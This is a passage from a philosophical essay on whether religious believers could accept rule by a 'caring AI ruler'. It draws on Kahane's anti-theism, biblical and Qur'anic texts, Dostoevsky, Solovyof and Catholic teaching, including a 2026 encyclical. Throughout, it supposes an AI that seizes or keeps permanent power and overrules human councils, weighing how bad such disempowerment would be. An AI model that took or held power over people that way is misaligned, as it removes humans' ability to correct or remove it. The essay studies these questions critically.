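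Kahane argues that a servant bound to a master for years differs from a free person in kind, not just in degree, even if the servant has many options and may disobey. This seems right about the servant's status, but it does not show that his life has no meaning. Many people with masters have found meaning in their work, their families or their faith.

Azadegan accepts the Meaningful Life Argument but thinks anti-theists can find a new purpose in rebelling against God, as he believes Sartre and Nietzsche did. Someone in the town could similarly devote her life to opposing the AI. But that purpose would not be an advantage of the AI's rule, just as a prisoner's purpose in planning his escape is not an advantage of prison.

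### Whether a good God could make things worse

Kraay and Chris Dragos argued that wide anti-theism cannot be true because a perfectly good and all-powerful God allows an evil only if it is necessary for a greater good or prevents something worse. If losing one's privacy to God is an evil, something must therefore outweigh it, and a world with God can never be worse overall than a world without him. Several other philosophers found this argument conclusive.

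Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, a defence published in 2021, answers that the argument compares the wrong worlds. God cannot help knowing people's thoughts, but he could have avoided invading their privacy by not creating them. His goodness guarantees only that creating them was better than not creating them. Kahane illustrates this with made-up values:

| | People exist | No people exist |
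|---|---|---|
| God exists | 10 | 5 |
| God does not exist | 14 | 1 |

God can choose only between the worlds in the top row, and he rightly picks the one worth 10. The anti-theist compares that world with the one worth 14, which God could not have brought about. Similarly, parents who have a child knowing that she will suffer some hardship do not wrong her merely because someone can imagine her growing up without it.

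Kahane's reply shows only that anti-theism is coherent. Whether a world without God would deserve the 14 depends on how much independence and privacy are worth and how much weight to give the suffering a good God would prevent.

A caring AI could also do its best for people and still leave them worse off than if they had governed themselves. But unlike God, it could bring about the better outcome by giving up power or never taking it. If it knew that people would be better off without a ruler but kept ruling, it would not be caring.

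### Kahane's four goods under a caring AI ruler

Of the four goods, the caring AI ruler would most clearly reduce independence. Kahane points out that people now depend on one another, but no outside will constrains humanity as a whole. Under the AI, one would. Its control would be shallower than God's in some ways, because it did not create people for a purpose and they would not cease to exist if it stopped thinking about them. But a resident would notice the AI's control more, because it would sometimes overrule her council and tell her so.

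Privacy would depend on what the AI chose to find out. To detect a man's cancer early, it might need his blood tests, his shopping records and a recording of how he walks. To prevent violence, it might read everyone's messages. It could guess at people's thoughts from such data, though it could not know them with God's certainty. But it could avoid monitoring people's bedrooms and delete what it did not need. Kahane doubts that God could restrict his knowledge in this way and still be the God of traditional belief. An AI can easily limit what it knows, so people could blame it if it did not.

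The AI need not make the world harder to understand in principle, since it is part of nature and obeys the same physical laws as everything else. It might explain more about the universe than people would have discovered alone. But residents who could not follow its reasoning would live with decisions they did not understand. Some would also miss working things out for themselves, which teaches people things they would not learn from being given the answers.

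Kahane thinks that humility before God would be appropriate because people really would be God's inferiors, though he finds this condition unattractive. An AI's intelligence would not by itself give it a higher moral status, so its subjects would be at least its moral equals, just as slaves are the equals of their masters. They would have far less power than the AI, but they would be wrong to think that they mattered less. The AI's rule would threaten only how far their moral status counted in practice, whereas God's rule would threaten the status itself.

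### Whether believers have less to lose

Kahane's view suggests an argument about rule by AI, though he does not discuss AI himself. If God exists, nobody has complete independence, privacy, understanding or equality, so an AI ruler could not take these away. Anyone who believes in God should therefore expect to lose less under an AI ruler than an atheist would expect to lose.

The argument is about what believers should think they would lose, and their belief does not change what they would actually lose. If God exists, atheists have never had complete privacy either, and if he does not, believers have always had it without knowing it.

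The argument has some force if having no superior is good in itself. Suppose independence is worth ten points, four for having no superior and six for running one's affairs without control by another creature. The atheist expects to lose up to ten points under the AI's rule. The believer, who thinks she already has a superior in God, expects to lose up to six. Her expected loss is smaller but still large, and it would be close to zero only if nearly all the value of independence came from having no superior.

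Believers still value privacy from other people even though they think God knows everything about them. A Catholic who goes to confession thinks that God already knows her sins, but she still expects the priest to keep them secret. Penner observes that privacy among people lets them choose whom to tell about themselves, which explains why it matters separately. God's knowledge does not stop her from choosing what her neighbours learn, but an AI that published her confession, or merely listened to it, would take away some of that choice. Believers can likewise depend entirely on God and still be independent of other creatures.

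The argument also proves too much. If it were sound, a believer would have less to lose than an atheist when a dictator seized power or a neighbour hid a microphone in her bedroom, yet hardly any believer would accept this as a reason to object less to either.

Most believers think God leaves decisions such as choosing a job or building a library to them. Even Calvin, who thought God had settled every outcome, expected believers to deliberate. For these believers, an AI that took over such decisions would remove choices that God had left to them. A defender could reply that a second master makes little difference to someone who already has one, but that would be true only if God already made those decisions.

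Azadegan quotes Kahane's more psychological suggestion that people may be unable to fully value privacy and independence while they believe that God is always present. Perhaps the decline of religion in the West made it possible to value them. If so, some believers might mind an AI ruler less than atheists would. But people can suffer a real loss without minding it, and Kahane thinks that believers under God lose something even if they don't mind.

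Anti-theists have the most consistent reason to dislike even a caring AI ruler, since they would dislike a perfect ruler. But they need not think that its rule would be nearly as bad as extinction. Kahane thinks that a life with severely limited privacy and autonomy would probably still be worth living, and he doubts that people would regret having been created by God. He also raises the possibility that no amount of happiness could make up for permanent subordination. If so, the medicine and comforts provided by a caring AI ruler could never raise *v*, the value of a future under an AI ruler, to 1, the value of self-government, but *v* could still be far above 0.

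## Why religions that accept God refuse other absolute rulers

The scriptures of Jews, Christians and Muslims mostly suggest that people who already have a master in God object to a second one more than others would. People in these scriptures refuse kings and handmade gods because they already have a ruler. The Hebrew prophets often compared this loyalty to a wife's faithfulness to her husband and called the worship of other gods adultery.

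Whether believers could accept the caring AI ruler depends on what they object to in other absolute rulers. It could satisfy those who object only to cruelty, but no improvement in the AI would satisfy those who object to anyone except God having final authority.

### Gods made by hand

In USCCB's *Isaiah*, a translation from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, the prophet mocks a woodworker who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to warm himself and roast his meat, then carves the rest into a god and asks it to save him. He never asks himself, "Shall I worship a block of wood?" USCCB's *Psalm 115* adds that idols have mouths but cannot speak and eyes but cannot see, and that people who trust them will become like them. The Qur'an similarly taunts that the beings people pray to instead of God could not, even together, create a fly or get back what a fly had stolen.

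The complaint against idols in these passages is that they are useless and their worshippers are fooling themselves, not that the idols are cruel. But an AI can speak and see, and a superintelligence might even be able to create a fly. Isaiah also challenges other gods to foretell the future, which an AI can sometimes do. If uselessness were the only objection, it would not apply to a capable enough AI.

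But Isaiah also contrasts a God who formed his people in the womb with people who form their own god. USCCB's editors note that these people make gods in their own image, whereas elsewhere in the Bible God makes humans in his. An AI trained on human writing is a much closer copy of its makers than a cedar statue, and greater ability would not change who made it. Greater ability might make the idolatry worse, since people today are more tempted to rely on a capable AI than on a statue. The Vatican has already raised the charge of idolatry against AI. The psalm also says that the heavens belong to God but "he has given the earth to the children of Adam", a line Governor Moore could have used.

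Muslims call the corresponding sin *shirk*, which means giving God partners. According to the Qur'an, God will not forgive people who die without repenting of it. Bowing to statues is the plainest case, but verse 9:31 also accuses Jews and Christians of taking their rabbis and monks as lords. According to a *tafsir*, or commentary, on the verse, Adi bin Hatim, an Arab chief who had become a Christian, objected that Jews and Christians did not worship their clergy. Muhammad answered that they did, because the clergy had forbidden what God allowed and allowed what God forbade, and the people had obeyed.

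The verse is polemical, and few Jews or Christians would agree that it describes them. The story's authenticity is also uncertain. In the version in Muslim and Quran's *Hadith 3829*, Muhammad says that the people did not worship their clergy but accepted their word on what was lawful. Al-Tirmidhi, who collected this version, warned that he knew only one line of transmission for it and that one of the narrators was obscure.

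Still, if obedience can amount to worship, a ruler who asks for no prayers may still be a rival to God. The commentary concerns authority over right and wrong, so Muslims who stop at red lights are not committing shirk. On this reading, an AI could allot river water without rivaling God, but it would be a rival if it had the final say on what God permits in marriage or inheritance.

### Gideon and Samuel

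In USCCB's *Judges*, the Israelites ask their war leader Gideon to found a dynasty because he has saved them from the Midianites. Gideon has just thrashed the elders of one town with thorns and killed the men of another, after both towns refused bread to his exhausted troops. But neither he nor the people mention the danger of a harsh king. He refuses for himself and his son because he considers God their ruler already, and tells them "the LORD must rule over you".

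Gideon then asks each man for a gold ring from the spoils and makes the gold into an ephod, a priestly garment or object that Israelites used to seek God's guidance. Soon all Israel is worshipping it, even though Gideon had declined to rule and had asked for no worship. People might likewise worship a modest AI even if its makers never asked them to.

The request for a king in USCCB's *1 Samuel* is harder to dismiss because it responds to corruption. The prophet Samuel has grown old, and the sons he appointed as judges take bribes. The elders ask for a king to govern them and lead them in war. People who would prefer an honest machine to corrupt politicians reason in much the same way. God tells Samuel to grant the request but adds, "They are rejecting me as their king."

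Samuel warns the Israelites that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens and their best vineyards for his officials. He will also take a tenth of their flocks. The people themselves will become his slaves, and when they cry out, God will not answer.

God complains that the Israelites are being disloyal to him by asking for a king, and Samuel warns that a king would exploit them, for example by taking their vineyards. The caring AI ruler would not take anyone's vineyard, so only God's complaint would apply to it. The indifferent AI ruler, which floods the fields and ignores petitions, fits Samuel's warning better than many human kings have.

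The people insist on a king anyway. God has made sure they know the risks, and he lets them have one even though he considers it a bad decision, whereas the caring AI ruler would have overruled them.

The Bible does not reject kings altogether. USCCB's editors note that 1 Samuel preserves two or three perspectives on how Israel got its first king. God later promises King David a lasting dynasty. But Deuteronomy requires the king to keep a copy of the law and read it all his life, and prophets rebuke kings who break it. Israelites could accept a king who was bound by a law he had not made and could not change.

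### The Antichrist and the Dajjal

Samuel warned about a king who takes. Christians and Muslims also have traditions about a ruler at the end of the world who gives.

In the New Testament, the letters of John use the word "antichrist" for people who deny Christ and for an enemy yet to come. Later Christians identified this enemy with the "man of lawlessness" in 2 Thessalonians, who works false miracles and declares himself God. Many also connected him with the beast in Revelation, without whose mark nobody can buy or sell. The Catholic *Catechism* describes a final deception that offers people an apparent solution to their problems if they abandon the truth. The idea of the Antichrist still has followers in Silicon Valley, where the investor Peter Thiel has lectured on it.

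Muslims expect the Dajjal, or deceiver, a man blind in one eye who will claim to be God. In reports of Muhammad's words, the Dajjal visits a people who believe him and commands the sky to rain, and their animals come home with full udders. Another people rejects him and wakes to find its land barren. He brings what look like a garden and a fire, but the garden is really the fire.

The Dajjal provides well for his followers, but Muslims are still supposed to refuse him. They object above all to his false claim to be God. He also uses food to punish people who recognize that the claim is false.

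The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyof imagined a far more agreeable Antichrist in a book he published in 1900, translated into English as *War and Christianity* (Solovyof, 1915). This Antichrist is a thirty-three-year-old writer in the twenty-first century. He is handsome, chaste and generous, and he believes in God but loves only himself. With the devil's help, he writes a book on peace and prosperity in which every reader finds his own opinions. Europe makes him president for life and then emperor. He ends war within a year, with little bloodshed, and ends hunger in the second year without greatly upsetting the rich. He is also a vegetarian and bans experiments on live animals.

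For two years Christians respect the emperor, some of them with enthusiasm. In the fourth year he gathers their representatives in Jerusalem and asks what they value most in Christianity. He offers the Catholics the pope's return to Rome with all his old privileges, the Orthodox a museum of Christian antiquities, and the Protestants an institute for biblical research with a budget of 1.5 million marks. In return, he asks them to acknowledge him as their protector and leader. Most of them go up and sit on his platform. An old bishop called John stays below and answers that he and his friends value Christ himself most, and will gladly accept every good thing from the emperor if the emperor will confess Christ. The emperor can't bring himself to do it, and a bolt of lightning, apparently the work of his court magician, kills John.

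John objects to a benefactor who wants God's place, not to peace, bread or even a world emperor. Solovyof makes John's decision easier by giving the emperor a secret pact with the devil. Later the emperor proclaims himself God and has thousands of Jews and Christians killed. The character who reads the tale aloud sums up the Antichrist with the proverb that all that glitters is not gold. The story therefore gives no reason to fear a ruler who really is good, but it does show that two excellent years would not prove his goodness. John's test would not work on an AI, because an AI could easily recite the creed.

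### The Grand Inquisitor

Fyodor Dostoevsky, whom Solovyof admired, had already imagined a tyrant who loves humanity. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan Karamazov tells his devout brother Alyosha a story set in Seville during the Inquisition. Christ returns, heals a blind man and raises a girl from the dead. The Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal who had nearly a hundred heretics burned the day before, has Christ arrested and visits him in his cell that night to explain himself.

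The Inquisitor thinks Christ asked too much of people. In the Gospels, the devil tempts Christ to turn stones into bread, to throw himself off the temple so that angels will catch him, and to take power over all the kingdoms of the world. The Inquisitor believes Christ refused because he wanted people to follow him freely, not because he fed or overawed them. But he thinks only a few are strong enough for that, and everybody else wants bread, something to worship and someone to take over the decisions that trouble their consciences. He and his colleagues have corrected Christ's work through "miracle, mystery and authority". They will decide who may live with whom and who may have children. Billions of people will be as happy as children, and only the hundred thousand who rule them will suffer.

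Krook's AI also relieves people of decisions about love and work, though it persuades them through better results rather than mystery. The Inquisitor goes further and plans to convince people that they become free only when they give up their freedom to him.

He also lies to them, claiming to rule in Christ's name and promising them heaven, though he expects them to find nothing after death. Alyosha says the Inquisitor's whole secret is that he does not believe in God, and Ivan agrees. Alyosha also doubts that anyone like the Inquisitor has ever existed, because he thinks real inquisitors wanted power and money. The caring AI ruler wants neither for its own sake, burns nobody and has no need to lie, so the loss of freedom is the only part of the case against the Inquisitor that still applies to it.

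Ivan's story is a difficulty for step 3, the claim that a superior AI could resemble God in the respects that matter. Christ could have ruled by feeding everyone and removing all doubt, but he refused. Alyosha notices that Ivan meant to accuse Christ but has praised him instead. Believers who admire this Christ accept God's rule partly because God does not govern as the Inquisitor does. They can still welcome an AI's medicine, because Christ heals the blind man and asks for nothing in return.

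The Inquisitor has a case. He asks whether Christ cares only about the strong, and a hungry man may reasonably feel that freedom can wait. But he also insists that free people will never manage to feed themselves, and many free countries have fed their people.

### Life under foreign rulers

Believers have often lived under rulers who did not share their religion, and their scriptures sometimes tell them to make the best of it. In Jeremiah 29, the prophet writes to Jews whom the Babylonian king Nebuchadnezzar has deported. He tells them to build houses, plant gardens, marry and have children, and to seek the good of the city where they are held and pray for it. The exiles had not consented to Nebuchadnezzar's rule and had no way to remove him. Isaiah 44, which mocks a woodworker for worshipping an idol he carved, ends with God calling Cyrus, a foreign king who would let the exiles go home,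 "my shepherd".

In Romans 13, Paul tells the Christians of Rome to obey the existing authorities and pay their taxes, because God has appointed those authorities. He probably wrote this when Nero was emperor. The Qur'an also tells Muslims to obey those in authority among them. One could apply Paul's argument to an AI that had seized power, since it would then be an existing authority. Defenders of the divine right of kings reasoned similarly and concluded that no one on earth could judge a monarch.

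Most Christians have not gone so far, because in Acts 5 the apostles tell a court that they must obey God rather than men. The exiles in the Book of Daniel set the same limit on obedience. They serve in the government of Babylon, but three of them are thrown into a furnace because they refuse to bow to the king's golden statue. Under a later king, Daniel keeps praying when the law forbids it and is thrown to the lions.

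Jewish law turned such compromises into a rule that the law of the land is the law. The rule goes back to Samuel, a rabbi who led the Jews of Babylonia in the third century. According to a source sheet on Sefaria, the Persian king Ardashir had ended the Jews' political and religious autonomy, but his son Shapur gave minorities authority over their own culture and religion, and Samuel recognised Shapur's laws as good and fair. In the Talmudic passage translated in Sefaria's *Dina d’Malchuta Dina*, a rabbi named Rava defends the rule by pointing out that Jews cross bridges that officials built from palm trees cut down without the owners' permission, though Jewish law forbids Jews to use stolen wood.

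The rule mainly covers money and property, and it does not oblige Jews to break religious commandments. The Talmud excludes from the rule tax collectors who take as much as they like. According to My Jewish Learning's *Nedarim 28*, Joseph ibn Migash wrote around 1100 that a law binds Jews only if it applies equally to everyone in the country. Some rabbis also reject laws that interfere with Jewish ritual or communal decisions.

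Rabbis disagreed about why a foreign king's law should bind Jews. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes the medieval commentator Rashbam, who thought citizens accept the king's laws "of their own free will". Maimonides also based the rule on acceptance, and took the use of the king's coins as a sign of it. By this standard, the residents of the imagined town accepted the AI when they first used its clinic, though using it hardly counts as consent if there is no other clinic.

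### Worship and dependence under a caring AI ruler

Suppose the caring AI ruler does not want worship. It leaves the town's church, mosque and synagogue alone, corrects anyone who prays to it and takes no position on what God permits. An observant Jew could pay its taxes and use its bridges. Solovyof's John might still hesitate to call it his leader, but it would not be asking to take God's place. Jeremiah told the exiles to pray for Nebuchadnezzar's city, Babylon, and this AI would treat believers better than Nebuchadnezzar did.

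Nebuchadnezzar, however, was going to die, and Jeremiah promised that the exile would end after seventy years. The AI's rule is permanent, and the AI alone decides how far its power extends. A rabbi might compare the AI to the tax collector who takes as much as he likes, even if the AI took very little. Believers who expect God to end all earthly governments would expect the AI's rule to end too, but that belief doesn't give them a reason to set it up.

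Suppose the residents come to depend on the AI for everything, though it still does not seek worship. It grows their food and teaches their children, and they ask it whether to forgive a brother or leave a husband. Dependence alone is not idolatry, since believers also depend on farmers and surgeons. But Martin Luther wrote in his *Large Catechism* that whatever people set their hearts on and trust is their god. A woman who turned to the AI first in every trouble, and could not imagine it failing her, might have made it her god without ever kneeling to it. The AI could discourage this and might still fail, just as the Israelites worshipped Gideon's ephod even though he had refused to rule them.

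Dependence would also make it harder to disobey. The Dajjal's rain and the mark of the beast both make food conditional on loyalty. A caring AI ruler would not starve a family for its religion, but the family would know that the AI could. Daniel avoided the king's food by living on vegetables, but a family in the town would depend on the AI for vegetables too.

These texts give believers strong reasons not to put an AI in charge, but fewer reasons to think life under one would be terrible. Jeremiah's letter is more relevant to what that life might be like than any belief about God is. The exiles had lost their self-determination to a foreign power that had no special love for them, yet Jeremiah thought they could live well. He did not think exile was harmless, and he expected it to end. But his advice supports step 5, the claim that disempowerment is not nearly as bad as extinction, even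 if the ruler does not resemble God.

His advice would be harder to follow under an AI that suppressed religion. Many believers would rather die than give up their faith, like the three men at the furnace. But a person can choose to die rather than worship a statue without thinking that everyone else would be better off dead.

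## Catholic responses to superintelligence

The Catholic Church has applied the biblical warnings about idols directly to AI. A Catholic could refuse an AI ruler because it is not God, because nothing people have made should govern them, or because whoever owned the AI would govern through it. The last objection would not apply if the AI took orders from nobody, as the caring AI ruler does, so it matters which objection the Church relies on.

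Catholics already accept rule by some created beings. They obey bishops and pay taxes to governments, and Aquinas would have wanted them to obey good angels too. A Catholic who refuses to be governed by a machine therefore cannot object only that it is a created being, and needs to explain what a bishop or an angel has that the machine lacks.

### Intelligence and dignity

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved three months before he died, argues that engineers use the word "intelligence" in a narrow sense. They call a machine intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. Human intelligence, according to the note, involves the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with other people. The note follows Aquinas in distinguishing *ratio*, or reasoning step by step, from *intellectus*, the direct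 grasp of a truth. It adds that people can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and concludes that AI performs tasks but does not think. Tornielli's article *AI* (2025), published in the Vatican's newspaper, repeats that the name "artificial intelligence" is misleading.

The Vatican's definition of thinking does not limit what AI can do. A machine that does not think in that sense might still surpass doctors at finding tumours and politicians at political strategy. The Vatican also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether later systems could.

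Catholics believe that angels are intelligent persons without bodies, so an AI's lack of a body shows at most that its intelligence is not human. For a Catholic, the important difference must be that God gave angels and people a spiritual nature, which engineers cannot build. Catholics can hold this belief however well a machine performs, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that minds are physical.

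The Vatican also denies that ability determines worth. It teaches that an unborn child and an unconscious patient have the same dignity as everyone else, because God made them in his image. On this view, a superintelligence would not outrank people by being better at thinking. The belief also gives some support to step 5, the claim that disempowerment is not nearly as bad as extinction. If a patient who can decide nothing for herself keeps all her dignity, human beings under a permanent guardian would keep theirs too. Catholics could still call the guardianship a grave wrong, but they could hardly say that the lives under it were worth little.

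### An idol that can speak

The Vatican begins its discussion of idolatry by observing that people are increasingly handing control of the world's resources to machines. It then discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass human intelligence. It says that some people look to AI for meaning as society drifts away from God, and that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry.

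The Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than the mute idols of Psalm 115 because it can speak, or at least seem to. It cites a verse in Revelation in which a statue of the beast is given breath so that it can talk. Yet it calls AI only "a pale reflection of humanity", since people design it, train it on human writing and keep it running. In the Book of Wisdom, a craftsman is better than the idol he makes because he has lived and the idol never has. The Vatican concludes that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and become slaves to their own work.

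Some of this would be less true of a superintelligence, which might run its own power stations and design its own successors. But people would still have made the first version, and the superintelligence could still be wrong.

The Vatican warns against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity with which to share responsibilities. A town council might do that each time it left a decision to an AI because the AI knew better. But the warning is about how people regard an AI, and they could obey an AI ruler without putting it in God's place, as the Jewish exiles did with the king of Babylon.

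The description of AI as a reflection of humanity raises the further worry that people who obey the AI may in effect be obeying whoever it reflects. The Vatican also objects in the note that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI and could manipulate consciences and elections. The caring AI ruler no longer takes orders from its makers, but they gave it its goals. If twenty engineers chose those goals, the town would still be living by their opinions long after they died.

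### Who answers for a machine's decisions

Most of the Vatican's case against letting machines govern depends on responsibility. The Vatican holds that only human beings are moral agents, who choose freely and accept the consequences. It quotes Francis's distinction between a machine, which picks an option by fixed criteria or statistics, and a person, who can also decide "in their hearts". People who use AI therefore remain responsible for the power they delegate to it. For example, a doctor who follows an AI's advice about a dose is still responsible for it.

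Humans can be responsible for an AI ruler's decisions only while some living person could have done otherwise. If a caring AI ruler closes a town's bandstand, the people who voted to give it power can perhaps answer for the closure. A century later, those voters are dead, and nobody alive can reopen the bandstand or take the power back. If the AI seized power, nobody ever delegated it. The AI cannot answer for its decisions either, if the Vatican is right that it is not a moral agent. Nobody would then be responsible for what the town's government did. The Vatican quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

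This objection applies equally to a kind machine and a cruel one, but it does not show that people would live badly under either, since people put up with the weather even though nobody is responsible for it.

The lack of a responsible person may matter more when somebody needs mercy. Suppose a man who once stole from his employer wants to be treasurer of the town's savings club, and 30 percent of men with his record would steal again. An AI could refuse him because of that risk. The Vatican quotes Pope Francis's view that a person's past behaviour should not deny him the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude compassion and forgiveness. A caring AI might agree and give the man the job. A Catholic could say that the AI had been lenient but had not forgiven him, since it has no heart to forgive with. His neighbours could still forgive him, but their forgiveness would no longer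 decide whether he became treasurer.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, returned to the subject in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. Umphrey's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Leo XIV presented it in person, with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah sitting beside him.

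Leo writes that humanity faces a "pivotal choice", which he describes through two building projects in the Bible. He uses the tower of Babel, which people build to reach heaven, as an image of power concentrated in a few hands. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah organises many groups to rebuild the city's walls, each working on its own section. Leo thinks AI is not inherently evil but is never morally neutral, and he criticises companies and states for racing to dominate one another with it.

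Leo wants many people to share power. A caring AI ruler would take power away from the companies, but it would not meet this concern, because no people would have power under it.

Leo also discusses alignment, the attempt to give AI good values. He says making machines moral is not enough; people must also be able to discuss the values involved openly and hold them to shared standards of social justice. Umphrey takes him to mean that even a morally aligned AI must remain under human political authority. On this reading, Leo relies on personalism, a Catholic philosophy that Jacques Maritain developed in the 1930s. Maritain based human dignity on a spiritual capacity to know and love God, which good behaviour could not give a machine.

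In the passage on alignment, Leo asks for less than Umphrey suggests. If the town's residents debated an AI's values for ten years and agreed on them before handing over power, they would have done what Leo asks. Their grandchildren could discuss those values but not change them. Other parts of the encyclical support Umphrey's reading better. Leo denies that AI systems have a conscience or bear responsibility, and he says people may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to them. A permanent AI ruler would have the final say over every such decision.

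Some of Leo's other beliefs give reasons to object to things the caring AI ruler would do well. He thinks work expresses people's dignity and helps them mature, so he wants them to be able to live by it, with financial aid for emergencies. He would not be content with a town where a machine ended poverty by providing everything. He also writes that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". He can't mean that the man with cancer should go untreated, since the Church has long welcomed medicine. A defender of the AI might answer that having no say in government is one more limitation through which people could flourish. Leo would presumably reply that weakness can open people to God and to one another, while the AI's rule would only make them depend on a machine.

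### What critics found missing

Leo never mentions AGI or superintelligence in his encyclical. *What the Pope got wrong*, a critique in the AI publication Transformer, compares the encyclical unfavourably with *Antiqua et Nova*, in which the Vatican said that AI's risk to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", though it thought human misuse more pressing. The critique also cites Dean Ball, who thought Leo should have considered what people ought to do once they are no longer the smartest entities on the planet.

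Leo could answer that Ball assumes a single scale of intelligence on which machines can overtake people. If wisdom requires love and responsibility, beating everyone at every test does not make a machine wiser than anyone. But an AI doesn't need wisdom to run a power grid or deceive a council. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* faults Leo for sidestepping a digital "other" that is not sentient as humans are but can manipulate people better than any human could. The Immanent Frame, a forum for scholars of religion, likewise warns that AI, unlike the internet, could substitute for human agency, and says Leo addresses this only "somewhat".

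Other critics wanted a better account of what makes humans different. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) points out that Catholic philosophers have long held that the human intellect grasps the essence of things, whereas AI only joins one piece of data to another. It argues that Leo treats this too briefly and vaguely to affect the debate about whether AI is conscious. *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, an essay in the Catholic magazine The Lamp, complains that Leo's reflections on human uniqueness have no practical consequences. For instance, they would not tell a student whether to let AI take notes, and they give a town council little help in judging when it has handed over too much to AI.

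A Hastings Center essay reads Leo as saying that anyone who lets AI replace God commits idolatry, and asks what would follow if an AI had in fact replaced God. It draws on Plato's question of whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers decline to choose between these because they think God and goodness are inseparable. That answer doesn't work for an AI, because it is easy to imagine one choosing to subjugate people. So even people who regard AI as God would have to judge its choices by an independent standard, and the essay concludes that they should regulate it instead of accepting it blindly.

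This is a good reply to people who would trust an AI merely because it is powerful. It has less force against the case for a caring AI ruler, whose decisions the residents could examine and usually find good. But they could do nothing about a bad one, since nobody can regulate a ruler that holds final power. People who accept the essay's conclusion therefore have to refuse to give an AI that power.

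### Benanti's case against a machine master

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, addresses superintelligence more directly than Leo does. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. He thinks wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul and do not come from computation, so a machine in charge would be a "lifeless authority". This lack of a soul may not trouble a farmer who only wants somebody competent to manage the river. Benanti also fears that a narrow elite will keep the benefits of AI, and that the technology will be used to watch and score people. The caring AI ruler would share the benefits, though it might watch people closely to protect them.

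Benanti's other objections apply even to a kind machine. He thinks people must not abdicate their agency, and calls it morally unacceptable to build systems nobody can control or to delegate too many critical decisions to them. He wants developers, companies and governments to answer for what AI does, and opposes giving AI systems legal rights. He also argues that killing people or taking away their liberty must remain "a human burden" in war, the courts and medicine, because the act loses its moral weight if a machine decides.

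Suppose the town's hospital often has one liver and two patients who need it. The doctors pick the patient who will benefit more 80% of the time, and the AI would do so 95% of the time. Benanti would presumably still want the doctors to decide. If they always followed the AI's recommendation, they would do as well as the AI, but the AI would in effect be making the decision. To carry the burden he describes, they must sometimes overrule the AI for reasons of their own, and some patients may die because of it. He does not say how many such deaths he would accept.

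The caring AI ruler could let doctors make decisions about livers, but it could still overrule them, and Benanti wants to ensure that "the ultimate power over life never resides in a circuit".

He would allow superintelligence to be developed with enough oversight if scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public clearly consented. Those conditions might allow a superintelligent adviser, but not the caring AI ruler, even if every adult in the town voted for it, because people cannot control a ruler they cannot remove.

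### How much a Catholic could delegate

Catholics who would let an AI govern are hard to find, and The Lamp and First Things criticise Pope Leo for asking too little of people who use AI. The Vatican accepts a good deal of delegation. *Antiqua et Nova* allows that AI can help people make decisions, provided that the systems are reliable and transparent and that users do not become too dependent on them. Someone who lets an AI set his insulin doses could stay within these limits. Pope Francis described the limit of delegation in a speech to G7 leaders in June 2024, when he warned that people would have no hope if they lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines.

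According to Umphrey, Anthropic has also sought the Church's advice on the "constitution" it uses to train its models. But he thinks training an AI to be a moral agent is just what Leo warns against. He contrasts Leo's view with that of Amodei, who took the title of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from a poem by Richard Brautigan. The poem imagines people freed from work and watched over by kindly machines, much as they would be under a caring AI ruler. Catholics believe that grace comes from God and people may refuse it.

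A Catholic could perhaps best defend the caring AI ruler by appealing to subsidiarity, the Church's teaching that decisions should be made as locally as possible. The AI leaves most decisions to the council, which is more restraint than many governments show. But subsidiarity is meant to protect families and towns from higher authorities, and the AI alone would judge whether it was following the principle.

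## Responses from other faiths and from those who welcome a machine god

Most other religious communities have no one with a pope's authority to respond to talk of superintelligence on their behalf, so their responses come from ministers, scholars and coalitions. Some refuse to be ruled by any machine, others object mainly to worshipping one, and others trust God to stop it. There are also people who would welcome a machine god, one of whom founded a church for it.

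### How the builders talk

The people who build AI introduced the religious language themselves. Hinton said of the technology, "It really is godlike." Altman has called OpenAI's work a "magic intelligence in the sky", according to the National Catholic Reporter. The Irish Times (2025) reports that Elon Musk compared the unchecked acceleration of AI to the creation of a "digital God". Woodward (2026) writes in *Building God, Fearing Doom* that in parts of Silicon Valley, AI is a vision of both salvation and extinction.

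Some of their colleagues dislike this talk. The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who said it was "almost as if they think they’re creating God or something". *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, called the fascination with machines that outsmart people "very religious". Mensch said he did not believe in artificial general intelligence because he was a strong atheist, but a machine could outthink people whether or not there is a God.

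In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, told Brickell that people take some comfort in discussing the big questions without religion. She thinks they are also afraid of doing what religious people do, such as praying.

On December 1, 2026, Elon Musk was the first guest on *God Coded*, a podcast from the Jewish magazine Tablet, where he said there was a good chance that God had made humans in his image (Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026)). In a preview of the episode, he also said that people are like gods to Tesla's Optimus robots and suggested that people might come to worship AI (IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026)). A Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), summarises his ideal as a superintelligence that guards humanity. He proposed that its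 goal could be to maximise humanity's collective freedom of action.

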